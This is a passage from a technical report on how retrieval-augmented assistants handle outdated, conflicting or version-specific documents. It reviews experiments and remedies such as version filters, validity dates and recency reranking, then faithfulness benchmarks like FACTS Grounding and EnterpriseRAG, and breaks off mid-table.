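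Amazon's standard prompt, which restricts the model to the search results, closely resembles the first order. An organization that uses it should expect the model to repeat whatever the documents contain. This is sensible for return periods and expense limits. The restriction does more harm when the documents restate public facts, such as a tax rate or a drug dose, because it stops the model from checking them against its training. Softer wording may preserve some of that check. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when prompted to use reasonable judgment based on its existing knowledge.

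Instructions are less dependable than the 2026 test suggests. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also told models to rely on their own knowledge and then showed them passages. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

The opposite instruction did not fully work either. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its training.

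Several differences between the two studies could account for the gap. Sun and colleagues used full passages where Jeripity Venkata used one sentence, and they chose questions with more than one defensible answer, on which a model's own position may be weaker. Plausibility probably explains much of the gap, because it made a 38-point difference within Sun and colleagues' study, with the same model and instruction. Company documents are nearly always plausible, so a line in the prompt telling the model to trust its own knowledge may give little protection against them.

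Models also relied more on a contradicting passage when the researchers repeated it several times. Repetition increased their reliance about as much as adding an explanation of why the passage was right, and sometimes more. Xie and colleagues had also found that models tend to favor the answer that more passages support. Scattered copies of the retailer's 30-day rule could therefore have more influence on the model's answer, even if the search also finds the new page.

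Trained knowledge can also interfere when a model grades answers. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer, and compared its judgments with people's on 50 examples. People agreed with each other at 0.90 and with GPT-4o at 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one disagreement, GPT-4o marked an answer about toothache as incorrect because it contained harmful advice, although the answer repeated the passage as instructed. An organization that uses a model to check whether its assistant follows the documents could have the same problem.

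### When an employee tells the assistant that a document is wrong

In practice, the person asking is often a third source. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school arithmetic. Before each question they inserted a claim from a user, such as "The answer is bank, I assume", or the same claim from a document, such as "The answer is bank, documents say". Some prompts contained a claim from each, and the two could disagree.

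The researchers measured how much a correct claim from a user or a document raised the odds of a right answer, then divided the user's effect by the document's. A ratio below 1 means the document had the larger effect. The ratio averaged about 0.90 and was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Most models therefore favored documents over users, but usually only slightly.

The preference for documents over users grew during post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text-trained model into an assistant that follows instructions. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 for the Llama models, so they switched from favoring users to favoring documents. For Qwen3 it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but they did not test this explanation.

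On average, the models followed a correct document claim 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong. When their own answer was right and the document claim was wrong, they kept their answer only 31% of the time. For claims from users, the two rates were 87% and 41%. The researchers deliberately made the wrong claims hard to resist by using each model's own most likely wrong answer. The averages give small models the same weight as large ones. The models saw only a sentence that mentioned a document, not an actual document.

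Suppose an employee asks the retailer's assistant about returns, gets "30 days", and replies that the page is old and the limit is now 60. The results suggest that the assistant may well stick with the page, particularly if its prompt includes a warning, like Amazon's, that a user's assertion may be false. In the experiment, conflicting claims from a user and a document largely canceled out, so the model's own knowledge determined its answer. The model has no such knowledge of an internal policy, so even a slight preference for documents, or the wording of the prompt, could decide the answer.

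The employee would probably do better to paste in the text of the new page than to say "it's 60 now." When Li and colleagues added details from the question to the claims, the difference between users and documents almost disappeared, with average ratios of 0.97 and 0.99. A dated policy would also give the model something to compare with the old page.

Even if the assistant accepts the correction, the old page stays in the knowledge base. The next person to ask will be told 30 days again unless someone passes the correction to the content owner, the person or unit responsible for keeping the page correct.

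### How the two rates affect accuracy

How much an assistant should defer depends on how often its documents are right when the model is wrong, and the other way round. For a given set of questions,

accuracy = both right + (only document right × following rate) + (only model right × resistance rate)

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions for an assistant with a well-kept collection, the document and the model are both right on 60, only the document is right on 30, only the model is right on 5, and neither is right on 5. At the average rates for documents in the 27-model study, the assistant correctly answers 90% of the questions where only the document is right and 31% of those where only the model is right. Its total is 60 + (30 × 0.90) + (5 × 0.31), or about 88.6 correct answers.

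In a neglected collection that mostly covers public facts, the document and the model might again both be right on 60 questions, with only the document right on 15 and only the model right on 20. Accuracy would then fall to 60 + (15 × 0.90) + (20 × 0.31), or about 79.7. The table compares these results with fixed policies and with two other pairs of measured rates.

| How the assistant behaves | Following rate | Resistance rate | Well-kept collection (60, 30, 5) | Neglected collection (60, 15, 20) |
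|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the document | 1.00 | 0 | 90 | 75 |
| Never uses the document | 0 | 1.00 | 65 | 80 |
| Average model in Li and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.31 | 88.6 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus in Wu and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.59 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training in Li and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.67 | 82.9 | 83.2 |

In both collections, the average model does slightly worse than the better of the two fixed policies, always using the document and never using it. How it compares with each policy depends on the ratio of questions that only the model gets right to questions that only the document gets right. The average model beats always using the document when this ratio is above about a third (0.10 ÷ 0.31), and it beats never using the document when the ratio is below about 1.3 (0.90 ÷ 0.69). Its partial resistance to the document therefore improves on both policies only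 between these two values. For example, if both get 60 questions right, only the document gets 20 right and only the model gets 15 right, the average model gets about 82.7, compared with 80 for always using the document and 75 for never using it.

The last row shows a drawback of making a model more skeptical. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a mixture of correct, incorrect and conflicting claims. Its resistance rate rose from 0.18 to 0.67, but its following rate fell from 0.92 to 0.65. By the same formula, the original model would have scored 88.5 on the well-kept collection and 77.4 on the neglected one. The training would help the organization with poor documents but hurt the one with good documents.

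The calculation treats every error as equally serious, although giving the wrong drug dose is far worse than naming the wrong film director. It assumes that the model always answers correctly when both it and the document are right, that it never does when both are wrong, and that an abstention is worth nothing. It also applies rates measured on public facts and planted errors to an organization's own questions. Genuine but outdated documents may produce different rates, since their contents were once true and the model may have learned the same old facts.

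An organization could replace the invented splits with real ones by sampling questions, having knowledgeable staff establish the right answers, and running the model with and without the documents. For internal policies, it would probably find almost no questions that only the model gets right, so the resistance rate would hardly matter and the following rate would matter a great deal.

The formula also gives the value of correcting a document. At the average rates, correcting a document on a question the model can answer without it adds an average of 0.69 correct answers, because the model resisted the document's error only 31% of the time. Correcting one on a question that both the model and the document get wrong adds 0.90. The retailer's return period is in the second group if the assistant finds only the old page and the model never learned the new rule. Making the model more skeptical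 would not fix this, because it still would not know that the limit is 60 days.

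## Experiments with outdated documents

Many of the experiments above planted made-up errors. An outdated document is harder to reject because it comes from a genuine source and was once right. Researchers have since tested models on facts and rules that really changed, and tried several ways to keep the old version out of the answer.

### Right answers that an old document overturned

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, September 2026) presents a collection of 317 reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each item has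 a question, a current answer, an old answer and a short document supporting each answer. The documents the model saw were only a line or so long and gave a year and a recommendation, which the researchers took from a dated official source.

They first asked each model the question without any document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. Then they asked again with the outdated document. The poisoning rate is

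questions right alone but not right with the old document ÷ questions right alone

This rule leaves out errors the model would have made anyway. It also makes the poisoning and resistance rates add up to 100%. As in the earlier experiments, the results cover only questions the model can answer from training.

The mildest prompt put the heading "Retrieved documentation from [year]" above the document and gave no instruction about using it. With this prompt, two small open models changed many of their right answers on medical questions to wrong ones: Llama-3.1-8B changed 16 of 53 (30%) and Qwen2.5-7B changed 19 of 51 (37%). Adding an instruction to follow the dated documentation wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction changed 19 more answers from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right.

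When the prompt gave no instruction, labeling the document "most current" in its heading by itself raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, though Llama's reached only 34%. A company page still titled "Current returns policy" two years after it was replaced has a similar label.

With both the label and the instruction, the rates varied widely by subject:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
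|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Each cell is based on 37 to 75 questions, so small differences mean little. Larger models were not reliably safer. The instruction mattered much less outside medicine. In law, Llama-3.1-8B lost 17% of its right answers under the mildest prompt and 20% under the strongest, so the jump from 30% to 66% did not occur in every subject.

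Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every subject. An outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper never states which prompt GPT-5.5 received, but its appendix gives one instructed wording for the behavioral tests. The model was therefore probably told to follow the document, and the 89% should be compared with the 66% and 75%, not the 30% and 37%. Jeripity Venkata's test also showed how much GPT-5.5's deference depends on instructions.

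Models can still benefit from being given documents. Without any, twelve models answered between 61% and 90% of the recent medical questions correctly. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current document, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their errors and kept all their right answers. That last result also shows that the extra text alone did not confuse them.

### Whether the model is only obeying

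One objection is that a model told to follow a document does its job when it repeats the document. This seems right for the 66% and 75% rates, which measure how well the model follows instructions as much as how well it judges. An organization still needs to know these rates, because common prompts, such as Amazon's, give a similar instruction, and the employee who asked still gets a wrong answer. But the organization would then look for a fix in the prompt or the old page, since a "better" model might just follow the instruction more consistently.

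The objection is weaker against the 30% and 37% results, because nobody had told those models to follow the document. Placing a document before a question could imply that instruction, as it does in a reading test, and this may well explain some of the overturned answers. But the models kept most of their right answers under that prompt, so they are unlikely to have treated the document as binding.

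A model can follow a document even when it labels the advice as outdated in a separate prompt. Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, and it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. Yet when told to follow the document, it failed 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without it. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so the label was not a reliable sign that it had recognized outdated advice. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations as uncertain and only one as superseded.

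### The same document on two dates

A cleaner experiment changes only the date of the question and keeps the document and instructions fixed. If the model merely repeats the document, it would give the same answer on both dates, but if it checks whether the document still applies, its answer would change.

For 50 of the reversals, official sources stated exactly when the old recommendation ended. Four models received the old evidence twice, once with a date when it still applied and once with a date when it no longer did, and chose between the old answer and the new one. The prompts contained no instruction to follow the evidence. The score is the share of old answers when the evidence was valid minus the share afterward. A model that always switches scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. Two further versions of the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, one in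 a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made the right switch in 6 of 50 cases. With an explicit end of validity, it made all 50.

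The dates-only result partly reflects missing information. A model told that some guidance dates from 2016 and that it is now 2025 can't tell from those dates whether anyone withdrew the guidance in between, so it would have to know that from training. An employee who finds a nine-year-old policy in a shared folder has the same problem. When the prompt stated the end date, the models only had to compare two dates, and the large models did that almost perfectly. The date influenced the answer through certain attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. The same heads contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold, which suggests that the models used a general ability to compare values rather than a separate ability to recognize expired knowledge.

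The small models often failed even when they were given the end date, and organizations often choose small models to save money. The test was also easier than real work because it had one piece of evidence and two answers to choose from.

The result suggests that the retailer could easily fix the problem by adding "This policy applies to orders placed before 1 March" to the old page. The model has to receive that sentence together with the 30-day rule, either in the same passage or as a label.

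### When the current page is there too

Those tests supplied the old document alone, but a search often finds both versions. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large test of that situation from changes to Wikipedia. They used software to find sentences that editors had altered between monthly copies, starting with June and July 2024. A small model, trained on 2,000 sentence pairs that people had checked, separated changes of fact from changes of wording. A larger language model then wrote a question about each changed fact, with both the current and the outdated answer. By the November 2024 copy, this process had produced 96,124 questions.

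The researchers tested a varied sample of 10,000 questions. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1, so a model's overall score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. In the prompt, the researchers gave the current date and when each page was last changed, and told the model to prioritize the most current information. The next table shows the results when they added one outdated passage to a current passage and two irrelevant ones.

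| Model | Score without the outdated passage | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 | 33.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues summarize this as a drop of at least 20%. The drop looks larger than the loss of correct answers because an answer that changes from right to wrong lowers the score by two points. Llama-3.1-70B's correct answers fell 12 percentage points, from 93% to 81%, while its wrong answers rose from 4% to 15%. Adding a single old passage more than tripled its wrong answers, which is still a serious increase for a help desk.

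The three models date from 2024, and current ones may well cope better. The effect of passage order also varied by model in a way that a builder could not easily have predicted. Llama-3.1-70B scored 79 when the newest passage came first and 54 when it came last, while Qwen2.5-7B scored only 5 with the newest passage first and 48 with it last. A builder who found the best order for one model could therefore get much worse results by keeping that order after switching to another.

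The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search had found only the outdated passage, but they more often answered that they did not know when it had found neither the outdated nor the current version.

### Searching within one version

Software manuals have the retailer's problem many times over, because each release adds a new copy of nearly the same pages. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) gives the example of a question about PyTorch 2.0, a release of a popular programming library. The question asks for the default value of a setting called "bias" in one component, but the setting did not exist until version 2.1. The right source was the 2.0 page, which omits the setting. Ordinary search ranked that page last of seven because the later pages describe the setting and so resemble the question more closely. Including "2.0" in the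 question changed its vector too little to make up for that.

The proposed remedy selects the document version before ranking passages by similarity. During indexing, software labels every passage with its document and version, reading them from file names or headings where it can and using a language model where it can't. When a question arrives, a language model identifies which document and version the question concerns. The system then searches only the passages with those labels and ranks them by similarity.

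Filtering does not help with a question such as when a feature first appeared. One of the researchers' examples is a feature of TensorRT-LLM, a tool for running language models. Every manual from version 1.2.0rc6 onward describes the feature, and the manual for 1.2.0rc5 doesn't mention it. The feature therefore first appeared in 1.2.0rc6, but no page says so, and a search can't find that statement however many passages it returns. A passage from one version proves that the feature existed then but can't prove that it was absent before. Stuhlmann and colleagues therefore have software compare each version with the next during indexing. A language model describes the differences, and the system stores the descriptions where a search can find them.

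They tested the system on 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. With the model GPT-5.4-mini, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 40.5% |
| Plain filter on version labels | 85.5% |
| Graph linking documents and versions, without stored changes | 86.1% |
| Full system, with stored changes | 94.4% |

The graph, a database of linked documents and versions, is the more elaborate part of the design, but it scored only 0.6 points higher than the plain filter, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison used only one model, but it suggests that an organization could get most of the benefit from correct labels and a filter, which ordinary search services already offer. The stored changes raised accuracy from 59% to 86% on questions about changes that no page states, but made no difference on questions about what a page contains.

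Across four models, the full system answered 84% to 94% of the software questions correctly, compared with 34% to 58% for ordinary RAG. (Xu quotes figures of 90% and 58% from an earlier version of the paper.) Both scored lower on 547 questions about five amended UK statutes, with 68% to 75% for the full system and 21% to 26% for ordinary RAG, evidently because long legal texts with small edits are harder.

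Archives often have gaps, so the researchers also deleted versions and asked again when features had appeared or changed. With about a quarter of the versions left, the system named the exact version 20% of the time, down from 82%, but it still identified the right gap between surviving versions 85% of the time. A company with an incomplete archive could expect vaguer answers, but not necessarily false ones.

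A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers chose them to test particular abilities, not to imitate what people usually ask. Many of the questions name a version, but a customer who asks "How long do I have to return an item?" does not, and may not know that there have been two policies. To handle a question like that, the builder has to make the current version the default, and someone must already have labelled the right page as current.

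### What each remedy needs to know

Version filters are one of four common remedies. All of them rely on metadata, but on different kinds.

| Remedy | Information it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the newest documents first | When someone wrote or last changed each document | A file transfer gives every page a new date |
| Search within one version | The version of each passage and the version the question concerns | The question names no version |
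| Record validity periods | When each rule starts and stops applying | Nobody enters the end date |
| Remove replaced documents | Which document replaced which | Copies survive in an FAQ or handbook |

Newest first is the easiest to set up, because most files already have a date. Ahmed and colleagues tested a version of it that reranks the top four search results by

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that something has been superseded

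Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, using recency lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in law and medicine. For example, GPT-4o's rate in law fell from 70% to 61%. But the poisoning rate stayed above 50% in every case.

One reason the gain is modest may be that the formula gives little weight to small differences in age. In a collection covering 20 years, a document that is two years newer gains 0.1 in recency, which adds only 0.05 to its score. An older document can make up that difference with a slightly better match in wording. If the retailer published its old page in January and the new one in March of the same year, both pages get the same recency score.

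Incorrect dates did more harm than missing ones. The reranking changed the poisoning rates only slightly when documents had no dates, but when the dates were incorrect, it did worse than ordinary search and never selected the current document in any of the four subjects.

Favoring new pages can also remove current ones from search results. In *HoH*, a search engine that discounted older pages cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%. The share with the current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Such a search engine would discount a rule that has not changed for years, even though it still applies.

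A language model used for reranking may favor newer documents without being told to. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put invented publication dates on passages and asked seven models to rank them. All seven promoted passages with newer dates, some by as many as 95 places, although the text was the same. The effect was smaller in larger models.

### The wrong kind of date

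A file in a search system has a date of writing, a validity period and a collection date, which is the day the software copied it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the collection date could mislead a model that also had the right information.

In one of their examples, an older version of a Wikipedia page lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. The researchers asked the model about Harris's team on 16 July 2025, when the newer version was already available. They gave it both versions with their true dates, plus a collection date for each. In one condition, the collection dates were 16 July for the newer version and 17 July for the older. In the other, the researchers swapped the collection dates and changed nothing else. These dates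 were irrelevant to the question.

Across 595 pages, giving the older version of each page the date that matched the question lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. On a separate set of 128 pages, telling the models not to choose by collection date left losses about as large. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points on those 128 pages. The weakness seems to depend on the model, so organizations running open models on their own computers have more reason to check for it.

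The effect was strong only when the collection dates were close to the date being asked about, and it nearly vanished when they were months away. But the dates would often be close for an assistant that copies its sources every night. For example, a customer might ask about today's policy when the software copied the old page this morning and the new one yesterday. Oh and colleagues recommend that builders test for the effect by swapping the dates on the same documents and seeing whether the answers change, which would take an afternoon.

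### When the older document is the right one

The newest document can be the wrong one to use, even when its date is accurate. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 test questions about German law with the help of a language model. Two of their examples show that the right version of the law depends on when the events happened. In the first, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order is unlawful because the rule allowing police to decide this themselves only took effect that August. In the second, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025. A system that always used the current text would get the first case wrong, and one that relied on training from before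 the 2025 change would get the second wrong.

Prior and colleagues had software extract the date of the events from each question and search only the provisions in force on that date. This improved answers for every type of question. Searching the web improved answers less consistently and tended to favor recent law where an older version applied.

A French study shows how well such a filter can work with good records. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) tested eleven models on 209 tax questions, each about the law on a certain date. For example, France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. The models averaged 2.7% when they had only the current version of each article, and 98.3% when a search picked the version in force on the date in the question.

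The 2.7% was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers chose questions whose answers no longer appear in the current text. The 98.3% is more useful, although most of the questions named the article to look up. France's official legal database also records the start and end date of every version, which few company help centers do. Its records extend to 2031 because some articles have yet to take effect. Cymbler and colleagues warn that a system might present future law as current, but they did not test how often that happens.

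The same need arises outside tax law. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) points out that a court judging a doctor's negligence needs the medical knowledge from the time of treatment, not the time of the trial. Companies have simpler cases, such as an expense claim for last year's trip or a faulty product still under its original warranty. Software is more complicated because a higher version number does not always mean a later release. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. Developers often keep fixing an old release after a newer one is out, and the *VersionRAG* tests did not cover version histories that branch this way.

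### Recording when a rule ends

Validity periods deal with these cases directly if someone records them. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) gives an example record for a guide to handling system failures. Software converted the guide on 14 August 2026, the platform team verified it the next day, and the "stale_after" field is set to 14 February 2027. That last date is best understood as a deadline for checking the guide again, because nobody knows in August whether the procedure will change in February. An assistant that treated it as an expiry date might discard instructions that still apply.

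Most documents state no end date. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a design for storing dated facts, records a period only where the text gives one. It discards vague expressions such as "later", because its designers consider a wrong date worse than none, and it treats a fact with no stated period as always valid. Under that rule, the retailer's old page would never expire. The design therefore depends mostly on the order of documents. Builders have to supply the correct order and list statements that cannot both be true, so that the later statement replaces the earlier one.

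Xu combines validity periods with a general preference for fresh material. A document outside its period gets a very low time score, and the system archives replaced documents instead of deleting them. On a test with made-up policies, outdated answers fell from 35% to 13.3%. However, the preference for fresh material could give a new chat message a higher confidence score than an official policy that is still in force. By default, the system's confidence in a document halves every 30 days unless use or feedback raises it. A policy starts at 0.90 but falls to about 0.11 after 90 days without either, while a new chat message starts at 0.30. A company using this method would need a much slower decay for its stable rules.

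Removing replaced content means the model doesn't have to choose between old and new versions. *ContextNest* does this by limiting searches to documents marked as published, and LinkedIn's latest-snapshot rule has a similar effect. Yadav applies the idea to single facts: when a newer statement gives a different value for the same property of the same thing, the software retires the old value. In the vendor's own test, ordinary RAG gave the replaced value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, and this rule reduced that to about zero. The rule works only if the software recognizes that two statements concern the same property, so it could presumably miss a conflict between a "return period" on one page and a "refund window" in an FAQ.

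Deleting the retailer's old page would protect most customers, if someone also found and deleted the copies in the handbook and the email template. But if the 60-day period covers only orders placed since 1 March, a customer who ordered in late February and asks in April would wrongly be told "60 days", because the assistant would no longer have any record of the 30-day rule. The assistant could answer that customer correctly from an archived copy marked with the dates of the orders it covers, as long as the system asks when the order was placed.

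## What faithfulness benchmarks measure and miss

Organizations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, to choose models and decide whether an assistant is ready for launch. An assistant that found the retailer's archived rule and applied it to the right order would give a faithful and correct answer, but most RAG benchmarks would check only whether the retrieved passages support it.

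### How the scoring works

In the usual method, a language model acts as the judge. It splits an answer into claims, compares each one with the passages the assistant received, and marks whether they support it. The score is

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the telecoms company China Mobile, uses this formula. The judge doesn't need a list of correct answers, so the method is cheap to run on private documents.

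Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant about returns, and the search finds only the old page. The assistant answers, "You have 30 days from delivery. You pay the return postage. We refund the card you paid with." The old page contains all three statements, so the answer scores 3 ÷ 3, or 100%, but it is wrong because the limit is now 60 days.

The opposite can happen with public facts. An employee asks for France's standard corporate tax rate, and the only passage is a 2018 memo that gives it as 33⅓%. The assistant answers, "The rate is now 25%. In 2018 it was 33⅓%." Both statements are true, but the memo supports only the second, so the answer scores 50%. If the assistant had said only that the rate is 33⅓%, it would have scored 100%.

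Evaluators do not all treat outside knowledge this way. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) rates grounding from 1 to 5 and has the judge neither penalize nor reward domain knowledge. Under that rule, the 25% might not count against the answer. Bloomberg's researchers use "groundedness" differently, to mean whether an answer cites at least one document that experts had chosen for the question. Two vendors quoting a "grounding score" may therefore be reporting different things, so a buyer should ask for the formula.

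### FACTS Grounding and FaithEval

The leading general test is Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It consists of 1,719 requests, written by people, about documents from fields such as finance, medicine, law and retail. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. For one about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, the model has to explain how the robot works and what it means for the people who do the job now. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document.

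An answer fails if even one informative claim lacks support, which is a stricter test than measuring the share of claims that are supported. An answer also fails if it dodges the request. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell, the reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3" fails even though the document supports it.

The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to contain an unsupported claim. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims will pass only 67% of the time (0.98^20). A FACTS score of 67% could therefore come from a model whose claims are nearly all faithful.

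In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results for a second version, with the same requests but new judges. They also tested models on factual questions without documents. These are some of the scores:

| Model | FACTS Grounding | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
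| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score of the 15 models. All of them now have successors, so the ranking is of limited use to a buyer. The more lasting result is that faithfulness and knowledge are largely separate. Gemini 3 Pro had far more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was no more faithful to the documents it was given.

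The judges are a bigger source of doubt than the margins of error, which are about two points for most models. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human ratings of 320 answers. The published precision and recall imply that people accepted 252 of these and rejected 68. Gemini caught only 33 of the 68 rejected answers and wrongly failed 42 good ones. GPT-5 caught 46 but wrongly failed 69. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people more often than either, but it would have caught no bad answers. The researchers chose these two judges because they did best on a measure that gives equal weight to good and bad answers. Averaging their verdicts helps somewhat, but a gap of a few points between models could easily come from the judging.

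*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, which is meant to improve on this by giving the judge examples of unsupported statements that people have marked. An organization could do the same with errors from its own assistant.

FACTS Grounding rewards a model for following a document even when it is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues state that a model must not bring in outside knowledge, "even if conflicting with the context document". An answer therefore passes if it repeats the document's error and fails if it corrects the error from training. The researchers took their documents from the web and did not plant errors, so the score doesn't measure how often this happens.

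FaithEval, a benchmark Salesforce researchers released in 2024, deliberately includes passages that support false answers, and a model is marked correct if it gives the false answer. The title uses the example of a moon made of marshmallows. In other questions, the passages contradict each other or don't contain the answer, and the model has to say so. The researchers found that larger models were not reliably more faithful.

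FaithEval is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a test's purpose determines whether deferring to a false passage counts as success. On its false-passage questions, a model gets a perfect score by always following the passage, which means a resistance rate of zero. The most deferential models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment would presumably have done very well on these questions.

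### Two benchmarks built for companies

FACTS Grounding supplies one relevant document, while a company's search often returns a dozen passages of mixed quality. Miao and colleagues built 983 test cases from 491 real questions in Chinese business logs, covering energy, medicine, law, finance, Communist Party organization and web search. The passages include related but irrelevant material in 447 cases, lack the evidence needed for an answer in 227, and contradict each other in 309.

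The questions also include about eight instructions on average. For example, a user might want quarterly revenue by region in a table, with "Data Unavailable" for missing figures and both sources cited if two reports disagree. On the cases with irrelevant material, the best model met 83.8% of individual instructions but met all of them in only 26.8% of its answers.

Miao and colleagues call this difference an "orchestration gap" and attribute it to difficulty in combining requirements, but multiplication explains most of it. A model that meets each of eight instructions 84% of the time, with independent failures, will meet all eight about 25% of the time. The low figure isn't evidence of a separate weakness, though it still matters to a company that needs every instruction followed.

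The table shows results for seven of the 13 models. The first two columns of figures come from the cases with irrelevant passages and the last from the cases with contradictions.

| Model | Claims supported | Met every instruction | Pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 76.6% | 21.5% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
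| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 26.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 19.5% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% | 21.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 67.1% | 26.8% | 41.4% |

None of the 13 models flagged even half of the contradictions, and a model's faithfulness score was a poor guide to how many it would flag. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest faithfulness score but flagged only about a quarter of the contradictions, while DeepSeek-R1 flagged the most with a middling score.

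Instructions on how to handle evidence, such as citing both sides of a disagreement, seemed to help models recognize contradictions. All 13 models did so more often when they had such instructions. The researchers did not assign the instructions at random, so the questions that had them may have differed in other ways. Still, such an instruction would be easy to add to a prompt, including Amazon's default one.

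The benchmark has no reference answers, so it cannot measure correctness. A model that repeats a false passage gets full marks for faithfulness. In the contradiction cases, a model that gives the right version without mentioning the disagreement fails. Only 27 of the 309 contradictions and 12 of the 227 knowledge gaps occurred naturally. The researchers created the other contradictions by having a language model alter facts in real passages. The tested models recognized these about as often as the natural ones, which is reassuring, though 27 is a small sample. The researchers checked their judge against people on instructions, refusals and contradictions, where it agreed 88% of the time, but they report no such check for faithfulness.

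*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), from the AI software company Onyx and the University of California, Berkeley, instead uses a fictional company called Redwood Inference. Language models wrote about 512,000 documents for it, including chat threads, emails, support tickets, meeting transcripts and wiki pages. The researchers then misfiled 8% of the documents and created near-copies with some facts changed, so that a chat message might update a figure in a customer record.

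Because the researchers controlled the collection, they could write reference answers for most of the 500 questions and measure correctness. They compared keyword search, vector search and an agent that explored the files with search commands for up to ten minutes per question. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers for all three. The share of correct answers was:

| Type of question | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent |
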